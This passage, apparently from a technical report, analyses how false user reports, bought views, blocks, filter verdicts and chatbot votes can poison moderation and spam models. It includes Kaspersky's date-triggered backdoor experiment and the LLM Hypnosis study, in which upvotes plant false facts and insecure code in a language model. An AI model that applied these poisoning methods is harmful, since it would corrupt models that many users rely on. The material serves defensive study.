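A platform can also give the model reports as an input alongside the content. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, describes how Gmail counted the spam and legitimate mail from each source, such as an internet address or a domain. The counts came from automatic classification and from users clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Gmail turned them into a reputation score for each source and immediately labelled messages from sources with very low scores as spam. With such a design, false reports about a few messages could cause false positives on everything else the sender writes, without any retraining.

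False reports in training data can also cause false negatives. If thousands of permitted posts have many reports but are correctly labeled as permitted, the model learns to give reports little weight. It may then ignore honest reports of real abuse.

The arrangement that looks safest uses reports only to choose which posts human reviewers label. Suppose a group reports 2,000 harmless posts about one town, and reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of the reports. This adds 100 false "violating" labels but also 1,900 correct "permitted" ones, so the model may become more lenient towards posts about the town.

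Reporting real violations selectively would work better. Supporters of two rival parties might each post 1,000 insults a month, with one side reporting 800 of its opponents' insults and the other reporting only 100. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, the training data would contain eight times as many violations from one party's supporters as from the other's. Although no individual label would look wrong in an audit, the model could learn to associate the more heavily reported party's slogans with abuse, as OpenAI's early classifier did with the phrase "all immigrants".

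False reports also use up reviewers' time. If reviewers can check 10,000 reports a day but receive 10,000 false ones and 10,000 honest ones, and they choose which to read at random, they will leave about half of the honest reports unread.

### Posts that nobody reports

Unreported posts are a plentiful but unreliable source of examples of permitted content, because users don't report every violation. Taylor and colleagues describe this problem in Gmail, where users corrected the spam filter only when they noticed a mistake, and many never used the reporting buttons at all. If 1,000 people receive a new kind of spam and 300 report it, a system that counts the other 700 copies as legitimate will mislabel 70% of the copies.

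The problem was even worse for legitimate messages that Gmail had filtered out, because many users hardly ever opened their spam folder. Sorting the folder by score could have encouraged them to look by making doubtful messages easier to find. But spammers regularly tested whether their messages got through, and they could have used the order to see how close they were to passing the filter. Google instead used rules of thumb to choose training messages, along with methods that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones.

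How strongly a lack of reports suggests that a post is permitted depends on how many people saw it and who they were. Suppose 2% of posts violate the rules, and a typical viewer reports 2% of the violating posts they see and 0.2% of the permitted ones. If one viewer doesn't report a post, the probability that it violates the rules falls from 2% to 1.96%. If 100 such viewers independently don't report it, the probability falls to 0.3%. But if the post appeared in a private group whose members all enjoy that kind of abuse, the lack of reports from 100 viewers is no evidence that it is permitted.

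Silence can also mean that people have given up. Participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people report content, were concerned that marginalised groups carry more of the burden of reporting. If members of such a group get tired of it, the abuse they receive will increasingly go unreported, and a model that learns from silence will treat it as permitted. To find out what reports miss, a platform needs people to label some unreported posts too. (Blocks, views and other passive signals are discussed under "Telemetry and popularity signals".)

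### Campaigns against Gmail and Facebook

The best-known attempts to poison a filter through user reports targeted Gmail. Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein does not show that any of these attempts changed the classifier. He also does not say how many false reports the spammers sent or what share of the training data they supplied. Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system, so a change in one component might not have let much more spam through. The campaigns are good evidence that spammers thought poisoning was worth the effort, though the spammers may have been wrong.

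The 2007 paper is weaker evidence of a threat. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers used software to create thousands of accounts, got people to solve the CAPTCHAs, and sent spam from the accounts. The spammers could also have used the accounts to send false reports, but the paper describes no such attack.

Groups on Facebook have used false reports to silence people. In December 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that reported activists and other government critics for invented violations. The network filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against its targets, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. According to BusinessWorld, Meta had already removed a separate Vietnamese group called "E47" in July 2021, whose members reported posts they disliked.

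Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022) write in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta removed a larger network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages in Indonesia. Its members worked together to file false reports, mainly against people in the Wahhabi Muslim community. They sometimes created a fake account in a real person's name, then used it to report that person for impersonation.

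The networks in both countries aimed to get accounts and posts removed. Neither of Meta's reports states how often they succeeded, or mentions any effect on a trained model or any attempt to cause one. The networks could still have poisoned a model by accident. If a platform removes a harmless post because of false reports and later trains on its removals, the post becomes a training example labeled as a violation.

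Bursztein advises against letting user feedback trigger a penalty directly. A platform should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and then combine it with other evidence. The same rule makes sense for training labels, since a false label can affect posts by people nobody reported.

### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine reports with what the platform already knows. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a post violates the rules divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by a factor r:

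odds after the reports = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × …

Here r is the probability that the person would report the post if it violated the rules, divided by the probability that they would report it if it didn't. Someone who reports 2% of violating posts and 0.2% of permitted ones has an r of 10. Someone who reports everything has an r of 1, so their reports carry no information.

If 2% of posts violate the rules, the odds of a violation before any report are 2/98, or about 0.02. A report that multiplies the odds by 10 raises them to about 0.2, a probability of 17%. Further reports raise the probability quickly only if they are independent.

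| Reports | Probability of a violation if reports are independent | Probability if all come from one coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |

When one member of a group reports a post and tells the others to do the same, the others' reports add no information about whether the post breaks the rules. Suppose a post starts with a 2% chance of being a violation, and the platform multiplies the odds by 10 for each report. After three coordinated reports, the platform will estimate a 95% chance, when it should have stayed at 17% after the first. If it automatically labels posts above 90% as violations, it will add this post to its training data with a label that is probably wrong.

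The factor of 10 is only an illustration. Each platform has to measure its own, preferably by having people check a random sample of reported posts. If 2% of all posts violated the rules and 70% of posts with a single report did, the factor would be about 114. Published totals are a poor substitute. *July 2025* (2026), the social app Jodel's transparency report on Saudi Arabia, lists 675,077 reports and 475,876 enforcement actions for discrimination and violence in half a year, or about 70 actions per 100 reports. Several people can report the same post, so this does not mean that 70% of reports were correct.

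Platforms can also estimate a factor for each person. A simple method is to estimate the share of someone's reports that reviewers will uphold as

(v + 1) / (n + 6)

where n is the number of reports the person has made and v is the number that reviewers upheld. A new user starts at 1/6, or 17%, which corresponds to a factor of about 10. After ten upheld reports the estimate is 69%, and after ten rejected ones it is 6%. The added constants prevent one lucky or unlucky report from deciding how much a new user counts.

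An attacker can exploit this by reporting ten pieces of obvious spam, which gives the account eleven times the weight of a new one. If the account then reports a harmless post by a political opponent, the estimated probability of a violation would rise from 2% to 69%. Scoring users separately by topic, as with annotators, would prevent this.

Who decides whether a report was correct matters just as much. If the platform uses its moderation model's verdicts, people who report what the model already catches will get excellent scores. Those who report abuse that the model misses will look unreliable, although their reports are the most useful for training. *Cleaning Up the Streets* also warns that a measure of accuracy that ignores users' perspectives could alienate committed contributors. Its participants had mixed views on whether some people's reports should take priority.

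Requiring many independent reports also slows a filter's response to new spam. Taylor and colleagues note that a spam campaign can change its source and wording every hour, so a filter has to adapt after relatively few examples. A cautious platform could hide or slow down a suspicious message after one or two reports, but wait for better evidence before adding it to the training data.

### Limits on each contributor

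A platform can limit how many reports it uses from each account without knowing which accounts are honest. Suppose its training pool contains one million reports, and an attacker's 200 accounts submitted 500 each, for a total of 100,000, or 10% of the pool. If the platform uses at most 20 reports from each account, the attacker's total falls to 4,000, or 0.4% of a pool of the same size. The attacker would then need 5,000 accounts to contribute 100,000 reports.

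Bursztein recommends either a cap of this kind or weights that fall as an account sends more reports. One possible rule would give an account a total weight equal to the square root of its number of reports, like the rule OpenAI's team used to sample traffic. An account with 500 reports would count as about 22 reports. The attacker's 200 accounts would have a combined weight of about 4,500, close to what the cap allows, but the platform wouldn't have to throw away any reports.

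A cap on total reports still lets an attacker concentrate on one topic. If honest users submit 10,000 reports about one religious group and the attacker uses all 4,000 remaining reports on the same group, the attacker accounts for 29% of the reports on that topic. Limiting each account to two reports per topic would reduce the attacker's reports to 400, or just under 4%.

Whether 5,000 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on how easily an attacker can get them. Meta took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and estimated that fake accounts made up about 5% of daily users (Meta, 2026). Those numbers suggest that many fake accounts are active at any time despite enforcement. Bursztein adds that limits encourage a market in fake and stolen accounts, because attackers need more of them. A political movement with 5,000 real supporters could use their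 accounts instead of buying any.

Honest users who report a lot lose the most from a per-account cap. With a cap of 20, a volunteer who reports 500 abusive posts in a language that few moderators read would have 480 of those reports ignored. If most honest reports in that language come from a few such people, the cap can even help an attacker. Suppose 50 volunteers each file 500 correct reports, and an attacker uses 1,000 accounts to file 20 false reports each. Without a cap, the attacker supplies 20,000 of 45,000 reports, or 44%. With the cap, only 1,000 of the volunteers' reports count, but all 20,000 of the attacker's still do, so the attacker supplies 95% of the counted reports.

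A platform can avoid this by raising the cap for people whose reports on the same topic reviewers have upheld. New users cannot benefit from that at first. Ignoring reports from accounts less than a month old would make Sybil accounts more expensive, but it would also exclude someone who joined last week and was immediately targeted with abuse. The platform can still send new users' reports to a reviewer without using them directly as labels.

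### Bursts and coordination

A burst of reports is the most obvious sign of a coordinated campaign, but a video of a real assault may also draw hundreds of reports within minutes. The number of reports doesn't distinguish the two cases, so the platform has to look at which accounts sent them and what else those accounts have reported.

Accounts that repeatedly report the same posts stand out quickly. If 5,000 accounts each reported 20 out of 100,000 posts, independently and at random, about 50,000 of the roughly 12.5 million pairs of accounts would have at least one post in common by coincidence. Only about 90 pairs would share two or more, and there would be roughly a one-in-ten chance that even one pair shared three. A group of 200 accounts that all reported the same 20 people's posts would therefore be very conspicuous.

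Real users don't choose posts to report at random. Fans of the same singer see the same insults about her, and many will report them without speaking to each other. A fair comparison has to account for which posts each person saw. It should count shared targets as well as shared posts, because members of a group could each report a different post by the same person.

Attackers also adapt to detection. Nimmo and colleagues found that members of the Indonesian network replaced letters with numbers when they posted about their targets, to hide their activity. When Meta faces new threats of this kind, its investigators first study networks by hand, partly to avoid punishing innocent users, and then feed the tactics they find into automated detection.

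A platform shouldn't assume that reports are false because they are coordinated. An anti-racism group may ask its members to report a post that breaks the rules. The platform can count the group as one reporter, as in the calculation above, and let a person judge the post. If the platform decides that the reports were malicious, it has to ban the accounts and also find and remove any training labels that came from the reports.

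### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would rely more on user reports to moderate content. Automated filters would focus on illegal and highly harmful content, and Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

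Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had worked on online harassment, worried that the company would now wait for reports before dealing with self-harm, bullying and harassment, according to Fortune (2025).

Meta published the first results in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The company said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since the previous quarter. In many policy areas, users reported a larger share of the removed or restricted content before Meta found it. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in US mistakes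 at more than 75%.

Critics questioned what these figures meant. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the 50% reduction. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes. At a constant error rate of, say, 15%, halving removals halves the mistakes without making decisions more accurate. The digital-rights organisation SMEX argued that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, so the prevalence figures probably did not reflect what was happening on its platforms.

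Later data partly support the second criticism. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the share of correct removals worldwide at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one in ten was still wrong. The two estimates may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that the share of correct removals rose much less than the fall in the number of US mistakes would imply. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled false positives.

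None of this measures the effect on training data, but relying on reports could make a model easier to poison. Suppose 10% of the bullying posts that reviewers label used to come from user reports, and now 30% do. A coordinated group that supplies 5% of the reports would increase its share of those labelled posts from 0.5% to 1.5% without doing anything new.

Bullying that nobody reports is also less likely to be in the training data, and Meta's usual figures may not show the gap. The "proactive rate" in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* is the percentage of violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. The rate leaves out posts that neither a filter nor a user catches. Prevalence estimates are based on sampled content, so they could include such posts, but they depend on how reviewers label the samples. Meta attributed some later increases in prevalence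 to changes in reviewer training and review workflows.

Language models are taking over some of the review of user reports. By early 2025, Meta was using them to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This could stop a mass-reporting campaign from wasting reviewers' time, but a model that has learned to treat a coded insult as harmless may also discard honest reports of it before a person sees them. In December 2025, Meta said it would move to more advanced models over the next few years and need less human review of reports in areas that are easy to automate.

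### Duties under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets rules for how platforms handle reports, including abusive ones. It calls a report of allegedly illegal content a "notice". Article 16 requires hosting services to let anyone submit a notice and to make it easy to include an explanation, the exact location of the content, the sender's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. Notices about child sexual abuse don't need a name or email address.

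Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices or complaints, and then to stop processing their submissions for a reasonable time. Before suspending someone in this way, a platform has to consider at least the number of unfounded submissions, their proportion of everything the person submitted, how serious the misuse was, and the person's intention where the platform can identify it. Considering the proportion protects honest people who report a lot, since 50 unfounded notices out of 1,000 could be ordinary mistakes, while 50 out of 50 probably aren't.

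These rules work better against one persistent person than against a crowd. If 5,000 accounts each submit one false notice, none of them does so frequently. A short campaign may also end before the platform sends its warnings. The duty to suspend applies to notices about illegal content and to complaints about the platform's decisions, so an ordinary report that a post breaks the platform's own rules seems to fall outside it.

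Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must handle notices from "trusted flaggers" first. *Article 22 Digital Services Act* (van de Kerkhof, 2025) explains that such arrangements used to be voluntary deals between platforms and organisations they trusted. Now a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, awards trusted flagger status. Both governmental and non-governmental organisations can apply, and they must show that they have expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report carefully, accurately and objectively.

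If a trusted flagger submits a significant number of inaccurate or poorly supported notices, the platform must inform the regulator. If the regulator finds good reason to open an investigation, it suspends the flagger's status while it investigates, and revokes the status if the organisation no longer meets the conditions. *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers under the EU Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that the Act also requires annual public reports on trusted flaggers' notices.

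Priority requires the platform to decide quickly on a trusted flagger's notice, but not to agree with it. If a platform gave a trusted flagger a factor of 500, a single notice would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to 91%. A politically biased organisation, or someone with a stolen password, could then create many false labels before anyone investigated. The platform can put the notice at the front of the queue and still wait for a reviewer's decision before it trains on the post.

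The Act protects honest users by requiring platforms to tell people who submit notices, without undue delay, what they decided, but this may also help attackers. Bursztein advises giving people who might be probing a system as little feedback as possible, as late as possible. A platform can't withhold its decision under the Act, but it can avoid revealing how much weight it gave the notice or whether the post entered its training data.

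Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of suspensions, which will help outsiders see how often platforms act against misuse. Outsiders won't be able to tell from these figures whether false notices affected a model, because Articles 22 and 23 contain no rules on training data. Micro and small enterprises are also generally exempt from both articles unless they run a very large platform.

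Complaints under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act may produce better labels than ordinary user feedback. People can challenge a removal, and the platform must have qualified staff supervise the decision rather than leave it entirely to software. If the platform restores the post, it has a "permitted" label that is much harder to fake than a click on "not spam". But these labels will come only from people who know they can complain and are willing to.

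## Telemetry and popularity signals

Most users never deliberately give the platform feedback by filing a report or an appeal, but it still logs what they view, share, block and mute, along with the decisions of its own filters. This telemetry covers nearly everyone and costs almost nothing to collect. An attacker can influence it without submitting any false labels, by behaving in a way that the platform will misread.

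The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists "telemetry tampering" and manipulated feedback as forms of "live data poisoning". An attacker could forge telemetry records, for instance with a modified app that reports views that never happened. Using Sybil accounts to produce real views and clicks takes less technical skill.

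The table lists the main signals and how firmly each use is established.

| Logged signal | What it can do in training | Is the use documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Past verdicts | Serve as labels for the next model | Yes, for Kaspersky's mail filter |
| Views and shares | Decide which posts people label | Treated here as plausible only |
| Blocks and mutes | Count against a post or its author | Yes, for ranking posts on X; only plausible for removing them |
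| Votes on answers | Make a language model favour the answers people liked | Yes, for chatbots; only plausible for moderation models |

### Kaspersky's attack on its own mail filter

DeepQuarantine is a neural network in the anti-spam software of the cybersecurity company Kaspersky. It temporarily holds back suspicious emails to give the company time to write new detection rules. The software then rescans each email, blocks it if it matches a new rule, and otherwise delivers it.

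The model's inputs are the names and order of an email's technical headers and the contents of two of them: the Message-Id, a unique identifier, and the header that names the sender's mail program. It does not use the email's text.

The model is trained on data from customers who have agreed to share it. Whenever the anti-spam software scans one of their emails, it sends the headers and its own verdict to Kaspersky, and the verdict automatically becomes the label.

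*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how the company's researchers poisoned this model. They imagined an attacker who wants a rival company's emails quarantined. The attacker writes headers in the style of the rival's, attaches them to emails full of blatant advertising or known phishing links, and sends these to Kaspersky's customers. The anti-spam software correctly labels these emails as spam.

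DeepQuarantine isn't given the advertising that led to the label, so it can only associate the label with the headers. The harmless comments labelled "abusive" in the earlier slice example had the same effect, but that attack required wrong labels. Here the model makes mistakes even though every label is correct, because it is given less of the email than the software that labelled it.

The researchers simulated the attack by adding imitation headers with the verdict "spam" to clean data. They tried several poisoning rates, measured as a share of the whole sample. The article lists the rates as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%" but later discusses results at 1% and 5%, so "1.5" is probably a misprint. They put the same share of imitations into the test data, as would happen if the training and test data came from the same customers.

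In the first experiment, the imitations contained the rival's domain name and a random identifier of the right length. Once they made up more than 5% of the data, the model had a strong tendency to quarantine the rival's real emails. If the training set had 100 million examples, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million imitations, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect.

Some mail programs write the time of sending into the Message-Id, so in the second experiment the researchers gave the imitations' Message-Ids the date on which Kaspersky would release the new model. A poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 100,000 emails in 100 million, was now enough to make the model suspicious of the rival's emails on that day. This was the lowest rate tested, so even fewer emails might have worked.

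The slice formula may explain why the date made such a difference. The training data came from before the release, so hardly any clean email carried the release date, and the imitations made up almost all of that slice. The attacker also doesn't have to do anything after training, because the victim's own mail program adds the trigger. In most backdoor attacks, someone has to put the trigger into new content.

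At a rate of 1%, the model relied mostly on the date and also quarantined more emails from other companies whose identifiers began with a date, which might reveal the attack.

An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so in the third experiment the researchers used a date one year later. The poison had no visible effect in any test. Testing the new model on live traffic before release would not have exposed it, because no real email would carry that date for another year. The experiment shows that a marker can stay hidden, but the article reports no test of how the model would treat emails with that date. By then, Kaspersky might also have replaced the model with one trained on newer data.

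Precision and recall hardly changed in any of the experiments, probably because the test data also contained the imitations, labelled as spam, so quarantining them counted as correct. A statistical comparison of the old and new models caught every attack except the delayed one (see "Testing a model before release and repairing a poisoned one").

Kaspersky was reporting on its own mail filter, and outsiders can't easily repeat experiments on its customers' data. It had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its product, though an article about finding and fixing one is good publicity. Securelist warns that a biased model could cut off a company's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers, but the harm may be smaller than that, because an email that passes the second scan is only delayed.

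### Popularity as a way into the labelling queue

A platform has good reason to check widely viewed posts first, since an abusive post with a million views does more harm than one with ten. But if the platform also trains on the resulting labels, the number of views affects what the model learns, and anyone with enough money or fake accounts can inflate that number.

Suppose a platform labels 1,000 posts a month and picks them in proportion to their views. Its posts get 20 million views in total, so a post with 1,000 views has a 5% chance of being picked. That month, 2,000 posts contain a certain party's slogan. Each has 1,000 views, and 100 of them (5%) are abusive. Annotators will see about 100 of the 2,000, including about 5 abusive ones.

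An opponent of the party now buys 9,000 extra views for each of the 100 abusive posts, which makes them ten times as likely to be selected. Annotators then see about 48 abusive posts and 91 permitted ones. The abusive share of the labelled posts with the slogan rises from 5% to 34%, although the opponent wrote none of the posts and the annotators labelled all of them correctly.

In general, let k be the number of posts in the slice, a the number of violating ones, and b the factor by which the attacker multiplies the views of the violating ones. If all the posts started with the same number of views, the violating share of the labelled posts is

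b · a / (b · a + k − a)

The opponent needs b = 19, or 1.8 million extra views, to bring the share to one half. The attack also works in the other direction. A seller of fake medicine could buy views for harmless posts that mention the product, and annotators would correctly label those posts as permitted.

Attackers can also use popularity to crowd other posts out of the queue. If someone bought 20 million views for unrelated cat videos, every other post's chance of selection would halve, and annotators would see about 50 posts with the slogan. That takes 22 times as many views as the first attack, for a weaker effect. Crowding posts out would be much cheaper on a platform that labels only the 50 most viewed posts on each topic, because 50 harmless posts with enough purchased views would fill that topic's queue.

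Genuine popularity can distort the sample in the same way. After a violent crime, abusive posts about the suspect's ethnic group may spread much further than ordinary posts about the group, and a queue ordered by views will be full of them.

A platform's ranking system also affects popularity signals, because it decides what people see. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, an article from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that the ranking model on X (formerly Twitter) learned that posts with many likes, replies or retweets are likely to interest others. The institute argues that this favours populist and right-wing actors, who get a disproportionate share of such reactions with emotional content, insults and disinformation. If a platform with such a ranking model chose posts for labelling by view count, its moderation model would learn about a political topic mainly from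 the most heated posts.

### Blocks, mutes and reports on X

In March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that selects and orders posts in its "For You" feed. A security researcher, Federico Andres Lois, analysed the code and concluded that groups of accounts could damage someone's reputation score "without recourse", according to Dark Reading's *Twitter 'Shadow Ban' Bug Gets Official CVE*.

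The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws, lists the problem as *CVE-2023-29218*. According to the entry, attackers could lower an account's reputation score by getting many accounts to unfollow, mute, block and report it, and people did so in March and April 2023. NIST's analysts rated the attack as simple and requiring no special access. The entry does not include the victims' names or how much reach they lost.

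Twitter disputed that this was a vulnerability, calling it a conscious design decision to let people block and report others and to take those actions into account in ranking. It has a point, since a feed that ignored blocks would be bad. But hiding an account from the person who blocked it is different from making it less visible to everyone else, which is what lets a coordinated group affect what strangers see.

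X has since rebuilt the system. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a version published in 2025 and found that the reputation score affected the feed only as one input to a ranking model. X did not publish the model, so they could not tell how much the score mattered.

The code that X published in 2026 still uses blocks, mutes and reports, though in a different way. For each post, X (2026) explained in May, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to take various actions, such as liking the post or blocking its author. The system then combines the predictions:

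score = Σ weight × P(action)

X published the weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, lists them, including these:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post through a copied link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
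| Report | −234 |

X's weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports it has received. The average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. X's developers explained this a day after the release, because many people had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

Suppose the model predicts a 5% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.002% chance that they will report it. The predicted like adds 0.025 to the post's score, and the predicted report subtracts about 0.005. If the predicted chance of a report rose to 0.02%, it would subtract about 0.047, more than the like adds. A coordinated group would have to change the model's predictions to have this effect, but a very small change could be enough.

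A model can learn to predict reports only from records of past reports, so a group could in principle mislead it with false ones, but it is unclear whether this would work. According to Antipov, comments in the code explain that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. A negative action also counts for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed. If members of a chat group follow a link to a post and all report it, their reports should not have the same effect as reports of posts that appeared in their feeds. The members might get around this by following the author first, so that the author's posts appear there.

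*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author reviewed the code with AI help, concludes with similar caution that the published formula subtracts no fixed amount for each report, but that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training or other systems at X. X can also change the weights at any time. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's feed, the August weights cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.

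X's ranking system determines the order in which people see posts, but it doesn't decide which posts X removes. A separate system checks whether a post may appear in the feed, and can hide it behind a warning or drop it. Its rules are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

This second system is much closer to moderation, but X has published less about how it classifies posts. X withheld the parts that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X argues that publishing them would help people evade the rules. Bekavac and Mayer found training code for an older abuse classifier in the 2025 release, but its data and some of its inputs were missing, and no part of the published system used it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether blocks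 and mutes help train any model that removes posts on X.

If a platform did use blocks this way, it would have to treat them as weaker evidence than reports, because people block others for many reasons unrelated to the rules. Suppose users block the authors of 1% of the violating posts they see and of 0.5% of the permitted ones. By the same rule as for reports, one block would raise the probability of a violation from 2% to only about 4%, and further blocks from the same coordinated group should not raise it.

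### Votes on a language model's answers

Many chatbots let users vote an answer up or down, and their providers periodically train on the votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one user could exploit this to change the model for everyone. The attacker has an ordinary account, can write any prompt and can vote on any answer, but has no access to the training data and can't edit what the model writes.

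The main training method in their experiments, called KTO, minimises the average of

1 − σ(f · β · (r − z))

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. The baseline z reflects how far the model has moved overall, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely. The formula has no term for who cast the vote or whether the answer was true.

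The attacker first has to get the model to write the false statement. In the study, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. Adding an ordinary question about the subject to the prompt helps the effect carry over to other users' questions.

The random choice matters because the attacker would have nothing to upvote if the model almost never wrote the false statement. If the model always wrote it, an upvote would barely change the model, for the same reason that an openly abusive comment labelled "abusive" has little influence on a classifier.

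The researchers worked mainly with one 7-billion-parameter model and checked the results on another of the same size. In the main experiment on invented facts, they used 2,000 training examples: 200 (10%) were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback.

The researchers first put poisoned examples directly into the training data to find out how much such training could change in the best case for an attacker. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%. These figures are an upper limit, not what an ordinary user achieved.

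Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also worked with only prompts and votes. Using hundreds of interactions, they got models to accept facts about an invented animal, repeat false financial news and write insecure code. The attack also worked with a second training method, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

The results rest on the generous assumptions that the simulated provider trains on the votes without filtering them and that a single attacker supplies a tenth of the data. In a real service with a million votes, 200 votes from the attacker would be 0.02%. Hillel and colleagues reply that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. This argument is more convincing for an invented animal that nobody else has mentioned than for a subject on which thousands of honest users also vote.

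The study did not test moderation. Its findings would be relevant if a platform let users or moderators rate a language model's verdicts and then trained the model on those ratings, which is plausible but not documented in the study. The attack might even be easier there, because the model may already alternate between "violating" and "permitted" on borderline posts. An attacker could repeatedly submit similar posts and upvote the verdict they prefer, without needing to ask the model for a random choice.

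### Protecting training data from manipulated logs

If the platform in the slogan example chose posts at random, the 900,000 purchased views would not affect its training data, but random samples contain few violations. Selecting posts by the model's scores, as OpenAI's team did, finds far more violations and also does not depend on popularity. However, attackers may be able to write posts that receive uncertain scores.

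A platform can keep checking popular posts first and correct for this in training. It records each post's chance of selection and weights the post by one divided by that chance. In the example, an abusive post with purchased views had a 48% chance and counts as about two posts, while a permitted post had a 4.8% chance and counts as about 21. The 48 abusive posts then stand for 100 and the 91 permitted ones for 1,900, which restores the true share of 5%. This doesn't work if the platform labels only the most viewed posts, because the others never get labels and so can't be weighted.

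Platforms can also discount engagement that looks inauthentic. If the platform recognised and ignored 80% of the purchased views, 13% of the labelled posts with the slogan would be abusive, instead of 34%. Selecting posts in proportion to the square root of their views would reduce the share to 14%, even if the platform recognised none of the purchased views. This method also reduces the influence of legitimate viral posts, whereas a filter for fake views may discard the views of real people who use the service in unusual ways.

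Votes on a chatbot's answers need per-account limits, as user reports do. The provider could also have someone check a sample of the upvoted answers before training on them. When a user asks the chatbot to choose randomly between two statements, its answer is weak evidence of which statement is true, so the provider could exclude votes on such answers.

None of these measures would have stopped the attack on DeepQuarantine, where the misleading labels came from the filter's own verdicts. To detect such an attack, the platform needs people who have not seen the model's verdicts to label a random sample of its traffic. Checking the poisoned training examples would not reveal the attack, because each one was in fact spam. The labellers would have to read ordinary emails in full and compare their labels with the new model's verdicts.

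Even then, a random sample can easily miss a small victim, just as random check questions can miss the one topic an annotator lies about. The platform must therefore reserve part of the sample for the senders, groups or topics it most wants to protect, and draw at random within each. Labelling must also continue after the release, because a delayed marker like Kaspersky's would not affect any real email until its date arrived.

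## Repeated retraining on live data

A platform that regularly retrains its moderation model trains each version partly on the results of earlier versions' decisions. Kaspersky's mail filter does this directly, because its own verdicts become labels. Even if people supply every label, removals affect the data, because nobody can view, share or report a post once it is gone. Readers may still report a post that the model wrongly permits, but often only the author can object to a wrongful removal. The training data therefore contains few counterexamples to a wrong removal rule.

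### One phrase through three rounds

In the earlier slice example, an attacker added 300 harmless comments labelled "abusive" to the training examples containing a certain phrase. This raised the share of those examples labelled as violating from 5% to 62% (310 of 500). Suppose, for simplicity, that the model removes every post with the phrase whenever that share is above half.

After the attacker stops, honest users write 1,000 new posts containing the phrase before each retraining, and 50 of them really break the rules. The platform keeps its old training data and adds new examples in one of three ways. The table shows what share of the examples containing the phrase are violating.

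| Retraining | Every removal becomes a "violating" label | The same, but authors of 10% of the wrongly removed posts appeal and win | People label a random 10% of the posts, and only those enter the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Round 1 | 87% | 81% | 53% |
| Round 2 | 92% | 85% | 46% |
| Round 3 | 95% | 86% | 41% |

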